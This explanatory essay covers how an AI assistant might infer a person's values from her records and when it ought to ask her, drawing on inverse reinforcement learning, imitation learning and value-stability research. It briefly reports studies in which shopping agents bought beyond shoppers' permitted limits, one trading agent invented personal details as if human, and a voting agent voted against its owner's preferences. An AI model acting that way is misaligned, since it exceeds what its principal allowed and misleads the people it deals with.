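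They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward function has to generate π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. Three bad explanations come very close to that minimum, because each takes only a few more lines of code once π is given. The first combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs π. The second gives a reward of 1 for whatever Ruth does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third changes the reward for whatever Ruth does to −1, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

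Sign reversal works on sensible explanations too. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(−R) = p(R). If the right account of Ruth is that she wants to stop and gives in to temptation, another account is nearly as simple: she loves dessert and behaves exactly like a weak-willed person who wants to stop. Preferring simpler accounts barely helps us choose between these two, although they imply opposite advice about the ice cream.

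The remaining step is to argue that a sensible explanation is more complex than the bad ones, which is a conjecture. To be right about someone, a planner has to include the strength of each of their biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must include facts like this, while a planner that ignores rewards needs none of them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have long tried and failed to find a simple rule for separating values from mistakes.

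This is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest program for Ruth's behaviour might well combine goals with biases, since her brain may work that way. The sensible pair could then be the simplest, and the bad ones slightly longer. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, even a small difference would matter, because an explanation ten bits longer would be about 1,000 times less likely. The proof doesn't rule this out. But the shortest program might instead describe neurons, with no separate part for values, and somebody would still have to decide which of its features count as what Ruth wants.

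### Copying her and doing better than she does

An assistant could still copy Ruth without knowing which of the four explanations in the table is right, because they all predict the same behaviour in the evenings. A digital twin doing her shopping would buy the ice cream, as she would. But to do better than Ruth by her own standards, an assistant has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

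Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point with his "easy goal inference problem". An observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a person would do after making any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open, even though the table contains far more than Ruth's recorder could ever supply.

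Christiano points out that accuracy, which more data and compute normally improve, is the wrong target here because a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To go beyond mimicry, the observer needs a model of the person's errors, which specifies what behaviour to keep and what to discard. He thinks writing one down is probably no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary training can't supply it either, because predictions score the same whichever parts of the behaviour the model treats as errors. Gwern's plan for a higher-quality copy would also need a model of errors.

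The problem is more serious in some situations than in others. Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. If Ruth takes a wrong turn on the way to work, it is clear without a theory of her values that she made a mistake. He doubts that such assumptions would be enough for designing a city or running a company. Ambiguity is also harmless when the same action is right under every plausible explanation. Whether Ruth declines jobs out of fear or to stay near her father, asking the hospital for three more days suits her. The ambiguity becomes a problem if the hospital refuses and the assistant has to choose between accepting and declining.

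### Assumptions from psychology

One reply is to limit the possible planners to those that resemble real people. Psychologists have documented many systematic errors, and none of them amounts to always doing what one values least. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Their model multiplies the value of an outcome d days away by

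1 / (1 + kd),

where k measures how impatient the person is.

Suppose dessert gives Ruth 4 units of pleasure at once and 6 units of displeasure the next morning, and let k be 1. At the table, the dessert is worth 4 − 6/2 = 1, so she eats it. A week in advance, the same dessert is worth 4/8 − 6/9, or about −0.17, so she would prefer to skip it. Without discounting for delay, it leaves her 2 units worse off. The formula therefore explains both why Ruth eats dessert every night and why she wishes to stop. It also makes a prediction the assistant can check. If Ruth orders groceries on Monday for delivery on Friday, the formula predicts that she will leave out the ice cream, whereas a rational dessert lover would order it.

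Evans and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated town. In three episodes, an agent went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that ignored temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The model with hyperbolic discounting put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59 per cent, because of the routes the agent took. One route to the café passed close to a doughnut shop, and an agent that wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to a nearer doughnut shop. The researchers also asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar routes. After seeing the agent go to the café in earlier episodes, people gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

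So behaviour can be informative once an observer accepts some assumptions about error. But 59 per cent is not much better than even odds, and the figure depends on how much random error is built into the model. The model also rests on the assumption that the undiscounted total is what the agent really wants. Another observer could accept every prediction about Ruth and still say that she knows what she likes at dinner, and that her Monday orders come from a misplaced sense of duty. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs that settle such questions *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share some of them because people often agree about who is being irrational.

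### What a good or bad model of error is worth

A person's errors can make their values easier to infer if the observer has the right model of those errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and tested how well an observer who knew the bias could infer each person's reward function. In randomly generated environments, seven of the eight biases could make this easier than it was with a perfectly rational person, if the bias had a suitable strength and the observer saw enough behaviour.

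People who value different things can behave the same way. In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward function was, so the observer learned almost nothing about which it was. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when speed mattered enough, and left the road to overtake. This driver's behaviour gave the observer half the information needed to identify the reward function. Similarly, someone with perfect foresight might skip dessert whether she likes it a little or a lot, while an impatient person eats it only if she likes it enough.

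The results were much worse when the observer used the wrong model. If it assumed noisy rationality but the person was systematically biased, its conclusions could be less accurate than its original guess, made before it saw any behaviour. The same assumption made Ruth's dessert worth 2.9 units. But in many cases, knowing the kind of bias without its exact strength was enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. It would therefore help the assistant to know that Ruth gives in to temptation, even if it didn't know exactly how strong that tendency is.

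Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an inference against it. An experimenter who tried to establish volunteers' true values would need assumptions about their biases, and if these were wrong, the experiment wouldn't reveal it. The assistant has the same problem with Ruth. Every evening it can check whether a theory predicts her behaviour, but it can't check the theory's assumptions about which behaviour is a mistake.

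Other researchers have worked out how much error the standard methods can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual models of human choice as wrong in most applications. It lists two ways to improve them: adding detail by hand or learning the model from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far someone's behaviour can depart from each standard model before it leads to false conclusions about R. Ruth's assistant could use these conditions to work out how accurate its model of her must be. But to check whether its model meets them, the assistant would need to know how her choices depend on her values.

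### What people say about their choices

Ruth says that she wants to stop eating dessert, and the simplest reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to believe her. Few people would object to assuming that someone's calm, repeated statements about her own aims are usually sincere. This assumption rules out the first and third explanations in the table. The second and fourth remain, but both lead to the same decision about the ice cream.

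Relying on what people say about their values, however, has problems as a general rule. Ruth has given two explanations for refusing the first job, one about her father and one about losing her nerve, and both sounded sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on details as trivial as the order of the questions. They also describe a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles in which people disagree about the rational choice. Some participants changed their minds about what was rational when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. Statements about values are therefore evidence, but they depend on who asked, when and how.

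What someone says can also differ systematically from what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this gap in language models. The researchers estimated each model's preferences and decision errors from its answers to questions, then used these estimates to predict the outcome of the final round of several games. Every model earned more for itself than its answers implied. In one game, two models left their partners with little, although their answers suggested a more even split. This is weak evidence about people, but it shows that answers can conflict with actions even after allowing for errors in the answers.

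An observer who finds such a gap between words and actions has to decide which is the better guide. For dessert, the words seem better. If Ruth says every January that she wants to learn Portuguese but never opens the book, her actions may be the better guide. People make these judgements case by case, using a great deal of knowledge about what people are like.

### What a pretrained model already knows

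A language model acquires much of this knowledge in training, before it processes any of Ruth's records. Its training text includes diaries, novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks, in which people explain why they and others did things they regretted. Its first explanation for Ruth's evenings and remarks would probably be temptation, and it would give little weight to the theory that she always does what she values least.

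Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity can't infer values. They think people can infer each other's values because they share normative assumptions. The most promising practical reply is that a model can learn these assumptions from what people write about each other. Writing is behaviour too, so the theorem also applies to the training text, and developers still have to assume that what people write about motives is a good guide to them. But they can make this assumption once for all users, and it is far more modest than specifying by hand every bias that Ruth might have.

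Having read how people explain behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model will be right about Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a model trained on both has to choose between them or mix them. On dessert, for example, it will have read both that people should resist temptation and that they should stop feeling guilty about food. The twins that Zhang and Ma tested were more rational than the people they imitated, which suggests that a model can know about human weaknesses from textbooks without applying that knowledge properly to an individual. If Ruth is unusual, the common explanation of her behaviour may be wrong, and what she does in the evenings might never contradict it.

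### Looking at how she decides

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer could also examine the process behind a choice. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She decides to see his cards. She may want the money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell from her code whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and so which motive she had.

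With a person, the closest equivalent would be a recording of the brain. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless there was also a way to identify beliefs, preferences and biases in the model. Alice's code is easy to interpret only because its variables have names like "Bob's behaviour", and neurons have no such labels.

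A recording of what Ruth does before she chooses might still be useful. If she opens a spreadsheet of salaries and house prices before declining an offer, she is probably weighing it up. If she deletes the email within a minute and then avoids the subject for a week, fear is more likely. These details are also behaviour, so the theorem still applies to them, but with ordinary assumptions about people they can reveal more than the decision itself.

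### Values that leave no trace

All of these methods need evidence to interpret, and some of Ruth's values may never affect her records. She might care enough about honesty to report a close friend for stealing morphine from the pharmacy, or her loyalty might prove stronger. If no friend of hers ever steals any, her five years of recordings would be the same either way. As with the untested square in the maze, a new situation would in principle resolve the question, but the assistant can't arrange a theft. It can ask her what she would do, but she may not know.

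Other values stay out of the record because people hide them. Suppose Ruth resents being the one who looks after her father. If she is ashamed of this, she may conceal it from her husband, her sister, and an assistant that she knows is recording her. Observing her in new situations won't help if she hides the feeling in all of them. The records would show a devoted daughter, and she may well be that too. Her wristband might register a faster pulse before each visit, but worry about his health would have the same effect. Even if the assistant guessed correctly, it isn't obvious that it should act on the guess. On reflection, Ruth might not want the resentment to affect what she does. An assistant that found her a reason to skip a visit would then be working against her.

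In other cases the person hasn't formed a preference yet. Ruth has never run a department, and she may have no settled view about whether she would like it. Her view could form during her first months as chief pharmacist and depend on whether she has a good deputy or faces a budget cut. A more detailed record of the past five years wouldn't contain it. A very good model might forecast what she would think in each case, but the forecasts would differ, and her present values might not favour any of them. Christiano suspects that if cognitive science ever answers the question of what a person wants, the answer may be "Your question wasn't well defined." For the job offer, that would mean there is no single R from which to calculate regret. An assistant that accepted or declined the offer on Friday would then help determine what Ruth comes to want.

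## Acting for the person, and knowing when to ask

When an assistant sends Ruth's reply to the hospital, rather than only predicting it as a digital twin would, it changes the situation it has to deal with next. Suppose it asks for three more days but gets the job title wrong because it has confused this offer with an earlier one. The personnel manager writes back to ask whether Ruth has read the job description. Ruth has never made that mistake, so her records don't show how she would recover from it. The assistant is therefore more likely to get its second email wrong than its first.

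### How small errors add up

Engineers who teach machines by demonstration know this problem well. Their simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a model to predict what an expert does in the situations the expert reached, then lets the model act. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical result, which two of them had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let e be the share of steps at which the model's action differs from the expert's, measured in the expert's own situations. If a step can cost at most 1, then

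cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + T²e.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 20 steps, the model can, in the worst case, fail at an average of 4 more steps than the expert. In that case all the errors fall on the first step, so an average error of 1 per cent across the 20 steps means a 20 per cent chance of getting the first one wrong. If that mistake leads to a situation the expert never faced, the model may fail at all 20 steps, and 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the errors are spread evenly across the steps and each one ruins everything after it, the average is about 2.

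Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model acts, and the expert then says what they would have done in each situation the model got into. The model trains on these answers together with the old data, and the process repeats. After enough rounds, the model's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is about 1 and the excess is at most about 0.2.

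Comparing 4 with 0.2 makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because e now means the error rate in situations that the model's own actions lead to, where 1 per cent may be harder to reach. The full bound also has a small constant. As the expert, Ruth would need the patience to read through the assistant's exchanges with the hospital, including the confused ones, and write what she would have sent at each point.

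Later work suggests that the growth with T² comes partly from how the model learns. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied models trained with the same logarithmic penalty as language models. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one rule covers every step. The older analysis implies that a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same total loss, but with the logarithmic penalty it needs only twice as many. Without further assumptions, interactive correction can't improve on this, although Foster and colleagues expect it to help in practice. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall, measured on a fixed scale, didn't grow with the length of the task.

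This is good news for an assistant that copies a very consistent person. For an expert whose choices vary, as Ruth's do, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, unless the setting meets a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. Their proofs also assume that some setting of the model's weights would reproduce the expert exactly. An earlier paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), describes a condition under which errors would not compound for a learner that knows how each action will change the situation. Ruth's assistant knows what will happen if it moves a calendar entry, but not how a personnel manager will reply.

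All these results compare the model with the expert, so an assistant that backs out exactly when Ruth would lose her nerve is scored as doing just as well as she does.

### A goal that only the person knows

Behaviour cloning gives a model no reason to ask questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a setting in which there is one. A person and a machine play a game with the reward

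R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H is what the person does, a_R is what the machine does, and θ describes what the person wants. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises it as it watches the person.

The machine then has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach, and nobody has to program either aim separately. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that the person may even do something that is worse for them in the short run because the machine learns more from it. Ruth might give up an hour of packing to explain which messages matter. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solves larger versions of the game with a method that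 doesn't require the person to be rational. In the solutions, the person teaches, the machine interprets the person's actions as lessons, and the person ends up better off.

Real people may be poor at this. According to the survey, doing a task well can be easier than teaching it in the best way, because a teacher must also consider how the machine learns. The game also assumes that θ is fixed and that the person knows it, which may not be true of Ruth. Finally, it assumes that the machine and the person have the same goal. A language model trained to predict Ruth's emails isn't rewarded when her life goes well, so its developers would have to give it that aim in another way.

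### When a question is worth its cost

If the assistant acts at once, it has to pick one action for every θ it considers possible, and the best it can expect is max_a E[R(a, θ)]. If it could learn θ first, it would pick the best action for each, which is worth E[max_a R(a, θ)]. The difference is the expected regret from acting now. With c as the cost of asking, the assistant should ask when

E[max_a R(a, θ)] − max_a E[R(a, θ)] > c.

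Ruth is on a boat, so the assistant can ask her only if the hospital agrees to wait. Suppose the right reply is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing, and the assistant thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she wants the job. Declining is then worth 6 on average and accepting 4, so even the better choice loses 4 on average compared with knowing what she wants. If the assistant asks for time, there is a 10 per cent chance that the hospital lets the offer lapse, which has the same result as declining and loses 0.4 on average. Having to deal with the offer on Sunday evening loses Ruth another 0.5. The assistant should ask for time, because the total expected loss of 0.9 is much smaller than 4.

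The answer depends on the assumptions, as these variations show:

| Situation | Decline now | Accept now | Ask for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.0 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| The offer lapses nine times in ten | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Ruth's own answer is right only seven times in ten | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| The assistant is 97 per cent sure she doesn't want the job | 9.7 | 0.3 | 9.5 |

The hospital might withdraw its offer while the assistant asks Ruth, but asking remains the best choice until the chance of that reaches 87.5 per cent. The threshold is so high because the assistant would otherwise have declined the offer. If Ruth probably wanted the job, losing the offer would be worse for her, and the assistant should be more willing to accept without asking.

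The rule also helps the assistant choose its questions. A question is useful only if an answer could change what the assistant does. If Ruth could receive one text message at sea, asking whether she could now live two hours from her father might settle the matter. Asking how much notice her contract requires wouldn't help, because the assistant would do the same thing whatever she answered.

The best time to ask is often before anything has happened. If 40 kinds of large decision each come up once in 20 years, the chance that any of them arises during a two-week trip is about 7 per cent. Asking Ruth about each one before she leaves would be unreasonable, but the assistant can ask one general question that covers nearly all of them, such as whether it should keep her options open if it can't reach her.

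### How well models know when to stop

The rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that things it considers 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of asking when unsure, using twins of 88 people who answer online surveys for money. Each person gave 25 facts about themselves and completed three short surveys on subjects such as immigration, crime and health. GPT-4o, acting as each person's twin, then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The twin answered a question if it gave its chosen number a probability above 75 per cent. Otherwise, the person answered.

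The twins answered 51.1 per cent of the questions. To check these answers, the researchers had people answer the same questions without first seeing the twin's choice. The mean error was 0.97 points on the questions the twins answered and 1.22 over all questions, which implies about 1.48 on the ones they left to the person. So the model's confidence helped separate easier questions from harder ones.

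The twin was probably too confident. If its probabilities had been calibrated, at least three-quarters of the accepted answers would have been exactly right. The rest would then have had to be wrong by almost four points on average, on a scale with a range of six, to produce the mean error of 0.97. The researchers chose the 75 per cent threshold by trial, as a compromise between accuracy and usefulness. The same threshold applies whatever the stakes, so the twin needs no more confidence to answer a question about health policy than one about the weather. Only 5.7 per cent of the participants fully trusted the system, and 42 per cent wanted to monitor its decisions.

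The evidence on votes is more favourable. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes agents that vote for shareholders, cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues in which language models used a person's past votes on policy statements to predict their votes on new ones. The predictions were accurate and well calibrated.

An agent can also recognise that it lacks evidence and act anyway, as Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) found with shopping agents in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They built scenarios from real purchase and review histories, then varied whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern, whether the item could be returned, how the price compared with the shopper's limit, and whether there was time pressure. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose how far the agent could go on its own: not buy, ask for confirmation, or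 buy.

Sixteen models tended to go further than these people would have allowed. They bought items that suited the shopper poorly, and they bought even when their own output had marked the evidence as missing. The instructions discouraged them from interrupting the shopper, which probably made this worse. The researchers also tried wordings from very cautious to very permissive, but none of the 80 combinations of wording and model matched an individual's limits as well as a small statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of that person's decisions. Its median score on the person's other decisions was 0.79, where 1 would be perfect.

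What it learned about clothes did not transfer to hotel bookings. Ruth's anger over the dental appointment may therefore be a poor guide to how much freedom she would give the assistant with a job offer. The participants were also playing a role with no money at stake, so they may have been more or less careful than they would be with their own bank accounts.

### Agents that bargain and vote for named people

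In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents spent real money. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 and a week to trade with the others, and could not consult its owner. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

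One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had predicted his taste almost perfectly, but asking him one question, or having a longer record of his possessions, would have prevented the mistake. Another agent invented details about having just moved house, as if it were a person.

Anthropic also ran three trial markets, and in two of them it randomly gave some people a weaker model. Averaged over all four markets, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. But people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had both models, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. An assistant that waits for complaints would therefore miss this kind of loss. The participants were volunteers from the company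 that makes the model, trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about larger decisions.

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which thirty students voted on ten real shareholder proposals. The following week, each student trained an agent by talking to it, and the agents voted on the same proposals. The agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Two agents matched all ten votes. If every agent had a 62 per cent chance of matching each vote, two or more perfect scores would occur less than 3 per cent of the time, so those two students may have trained their agents better than the others did.

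One of the two students noticed after about 20 questions that the agent kept returning to topics she had already covered. She told it to ask ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student had the agent argue with his answers and needed only a few exchanges. Both methods are ways to find evidence that the agent lacks, as the theory of asking recommends. But two students out of 30 are weak evidence, especially because the teachers looked for explanations after seeing the scores.

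In a later session, the agents could trade votes for tokens, and the students could only watch. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she had told the agent what she believed but not how strongly. An agent needs this information to bargain, and a voting record doesn't contain it. The agents in this class ran on a small model, and newer ones may bargain more sensibly. Habermolt, a deliberation system covered in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, takes a safer approach by letting people revise what their agents say as their views change.

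### How far check-ins can go

Gwern argues that imitating one person with frequent check-ins "has good solutions and regret bounds", citing DAgger and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent he describes trains on every correction, so it should ask many questions at first and fewer over time, until only a few hard ones a day remain.

This is convincing for decisions that come up often and are easy to undo. If the assistant books Ruth a window seat and she says she prefers the aisle, the mistake affects one journey and her correction improves every later one. The guarantees are weaker for a job offer, because they describe how a learner does after many rounds, and this decision may have only one. If the assistant declines and the hospital appoints somebody else, Ruth can't take over the next day and put it right. In the DAgger bound, u can then be as large as T, which brings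 the possible extra cost back up from 0.2 to 4. Her correction on Sunday would also come too late to help with this offer, and the next one might be years away.

A confident error is harder to catch. In the last row of the job table, the assistant is 97 per cent sure that Ruth doesn't want the post, so it declines without asking. If the true probability is 60 per cent, the expected loss from declining is 4, but the assistant calculates 0.3. A model that has overfitted to her two earlier refusals could easily make this mistake. Gwern suggests fine-tuning several copies of the model and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. That should catch errors that differ from copy to copy, but the copies could all make this one because they would have learned from the same two refusals.

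The assistant could also check a random sample of its high-confidence decisions with Ruth, much as the survey workers checked their twins. If she agrees with only 80 per cent of the choices it rated as 97 per cent likely to be right, it should lower its confidence. But most of the sample would be about groceries and shifts, and good calibration on those doesn't guarantee good calibration on decisions about jobs.

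Each check also takes some of Ruth's time. At Gwern's figure of 99 per cent autonomy, an assistant that makes 100 decisions a day asks one question. But he also wants people to run large numbers of agents. Agents that together make 10,000 decisions a day would ask Ruth 100 questions, which would take her 50 minutes at half a minute each. To ask only three, they would need 99.97 per cent autonomy. Gwern says that meaningful supervision depends on agents learning fast enough not to overload the people they act for.

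Ruth would probably start approving things without reading them long before the hundredth question. The assistant would then still be interrupting her, but its questions would yield almost no information. Worse, if it trained on those approvals, it would become more confident for no good reason.

Ruth's digital twin may be an unreliable substitute for asking her, even for the easier questions. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared real customers with language models that imitated customers talking to a shopping assistant. The imitations chose different products from the real customers. Models used as judges agreed well with people about whether the assistant had completed the task, but they overestimated how satisfied people were. A twin with the same bias would approve too much, and it would repeat any mistake about Ruth that the assistant had learned from the same records.

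Ruth also won't know the answer to some questions. Gwern's reply to doubts about what is good is "You just ask your principal", but she may not know whether she would enjoy running a department. If her answer is right only seven times in ten, the advantage of asking over declining falls from 3.1 to 0.4. Students in the Stanford class had this difficulty with ordinary political questions. Claude sometimes stated a principle that felt right once they saw it, but at other times they felt that it was doing their thinking for them. Asking more questions doesn't help much here, but the assistant could help Ruth find out, for example by arranging a call with the current deputy or a day's visit to the department.

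The best plan might also be one that Ruth would never have thought of. For example, the hospital might let her share the post for a year and work on site two days a week, so she could stay close to her father and find out whether she likes the work. Since she has never proposed anything like this, an imitator has no example to copy. The assistant would have to devise the plan itself and then ask for her approval.

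A bargaining experiment suggests that people often reject or dilute such plans. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The same language model suggested offers in one game, commented on the player's own offers in another, and could trade on the player's behalf in a third. People most often preferred having it suggest offers (44 per cent, against 19 for having it trade for them), but groups earned significantly more only when they could delegate. The model's offers created more value for the group than people's own did, but when players had the final say, they changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to the kinds of trade people usually make.

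So the simple rule overlooks the chance that Ruth, when asked, will turn down the better plan. But Zhu and colleagues could identify the better trades only because they had assigned each player a value for every chip, and nobody has assigned Ruth a value for a shared post. If she crosses it out, she may be losing her nerve for a third time, or she may know that her father can't be alone for two days. Gwern's bounds don't help distinguish these cases, because they limit how much worse than Ruth an imitator can do, and the plan is meant to do better than she would. An assistant that sent the proposal without asking might get her an arrangement she comes to love, but on Sunday evening she would probably be angrier than she was about the dentist.

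## When the person changes, and when the model changes them

Suppose the hospital agrees to a shared post and Ruth takes it. A year of running a department could change what she wants from work, and her older records would describe someone slightly different. She has probably changed a little since she turned down the first job three years ago. An assistant that learns from five years of records needs some idea of how quickly those records go out of date.

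### How much people change

Psychologists usually measure stability by asking many people the same questions years apart and correlating the two sets of answers. The correlation is high if people keep the same rank relative to one another.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times from 2008 to 2020 about nine values, such as security, achievement and hedonism (*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, 2022). The average correlation between one survey and the next, one to three years later, was 0.53. Over the full 12 years, it was 0.44.

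Surveys only a year apart already showed most of that apparent change, with an average correlation of 0.54. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so most of the difference between those surveys must be noise, such as passing moods and careless answers. Dividing 0.44 by 0.54 removes most of the noise and leaves a correlation of about 0.82. Life satisfaction follows the same pattern. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* reports a correlation of 0.66 over six years, while other studies found only 0.74 to 0.82 over two to four weeks.

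People differed widely in how much their values changed. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and at least one person had almost reversed the order. Millennials, the youngest group, averaged 0.48 and baby boomers 0.64. A German study, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed people from about the age of 21 into their forties. For values such as tradition and security, the correlation between successive surveys rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.72 at the end. Ruth is about 40, so she is probably past the years of fastest change.

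Personality traits also shift, and more than people expect. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people. They looked at changes in average levels, which correlations miss because a change that everybody shares doesn't affect how people rank. Average extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations between the ages of 15 and 90 (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). Overall, personality traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction. Yet 887 Americans who were asked how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime rated the five personality traits among the most stable. They were rating people in general, but Ruth may well underestimate how much she herself will change if the assistant asks what she will want in ten years.

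A person's ranking on a personality trait in old age may bear little relation to their ranking in youth. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) used ratings that Scottish teachers gave their pupils around 1950 on traits such as perseverance and self-confidence. When 174 of those pupils rated themselves at 77, simple correlations between the two sets of ratings showed no significant stability. This was partly because the teachers and their former pupils used the rating scale differently. When the researchers allowed for such differences, one trait, stability of moods, persisted. They also cite a study of Harvard graduates in which correlations between the ages of 22 and 67 ranged from 0.19 to 0.38.

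### How long to trust old records

Ruth's old records are plentiful but partly out of date, and her recent ones are up to date but scarce. A common compromise is to give each record a weight that shrinks with its age:

weight = 2^(−age / h),

where h is the half-life, the time it takes for a record to lose half its weight. The remark about her father is three years old. With a half-life of one year it has an eighth of the weight of something she said today, and with a half-life of ten years it has about four-fifths.

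If the weight of evidence halves every year, five years of steady recording amount to 1.4 years of evidence at full weight, and the total could never exceed 1.44 years, even if she recorded herself for the rest of her life. If the weight halves every ten years, the same five years amount to 4.2.

Surveys give a rough idea of how fast traits really change. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports average correlations of 0.675 over the first half of a six-year course, 0.692 over the second half and 0.564 over the whole course. Suppose that each figure is the true stability multiplied by a constant k, which represents noise in the questionnaire. If change in one half doesn't depend on change in the other, the true stabilities multiply, so

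k = (0.675 × 0.692) / 0.564 ≈ 0.83.

The true six-year stability is then 0.564/0.83, or about 0.68. If it keeps falling at that rate, it halves about every 11 years. The same calculation for the Dutch values gives a half-life of nearly 40 years. Both figures are rough, and the students were at an age when people change quickly.

The best half-life for weighting records isn't the same as the half-life of the trait, because it also depends on how often the assistant sees relevant evidence. Suppose a preference drifts at random by a typical amount d in a year, and the assistant observes it n times a year with a typical error σ. If the record is long, the average squared error of the weighted estimate is

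½ (λσ²/n + d²/λ), where λ = 0.69/h.

The term λσ²/n is the error from noise, which grows if the assistant forgets too quickly. The term d²/λ is the error from staleness, which grows if it forgets too slowly. The total is smallest when

h = 0.69 × σ / (d√n).

If σ is four times d, the best half-life for Ruth's taste in food is about two months, assuming she chooses her dinner 300 times a year. For job offers, which have come twice in five years, it is 4.4 years. An assistant that used one half-life for everything would either rely on her old taste in food for too long or discard nearly all its information about her career.

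With the best half-life, the error is dσ/√n, which doesn't depend on how many years she has been recording. To learn more about what she wants from work now, the assistant needs more evidence per year, which it could get by asking her, for example.

The value of σ also depends on the type of evidence. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures of people's willingness to take risks. They estimated that 61 per cent of the difference between people's scores was something other than random error when people described their own attitude to risk, but only 25 per cent when researchers inferred it from behaviour in tasks such as choosing between lotteries. One uncharacteristic choice is therefore weak evidence that Ruth has changed.

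Steady forgetting also fails when a change is sudden. If Ruth's father moves in with her sister, his distance from Ruth's home immediately stops being a reason to decline a job. But with a half-life of 4.4 years, the remark in the kitchen would still carry more than three-fifths of the weight of something she said the morning he moved. Keeping the profile current requires detecting that one event has made an apparently unrelated record obsolete.

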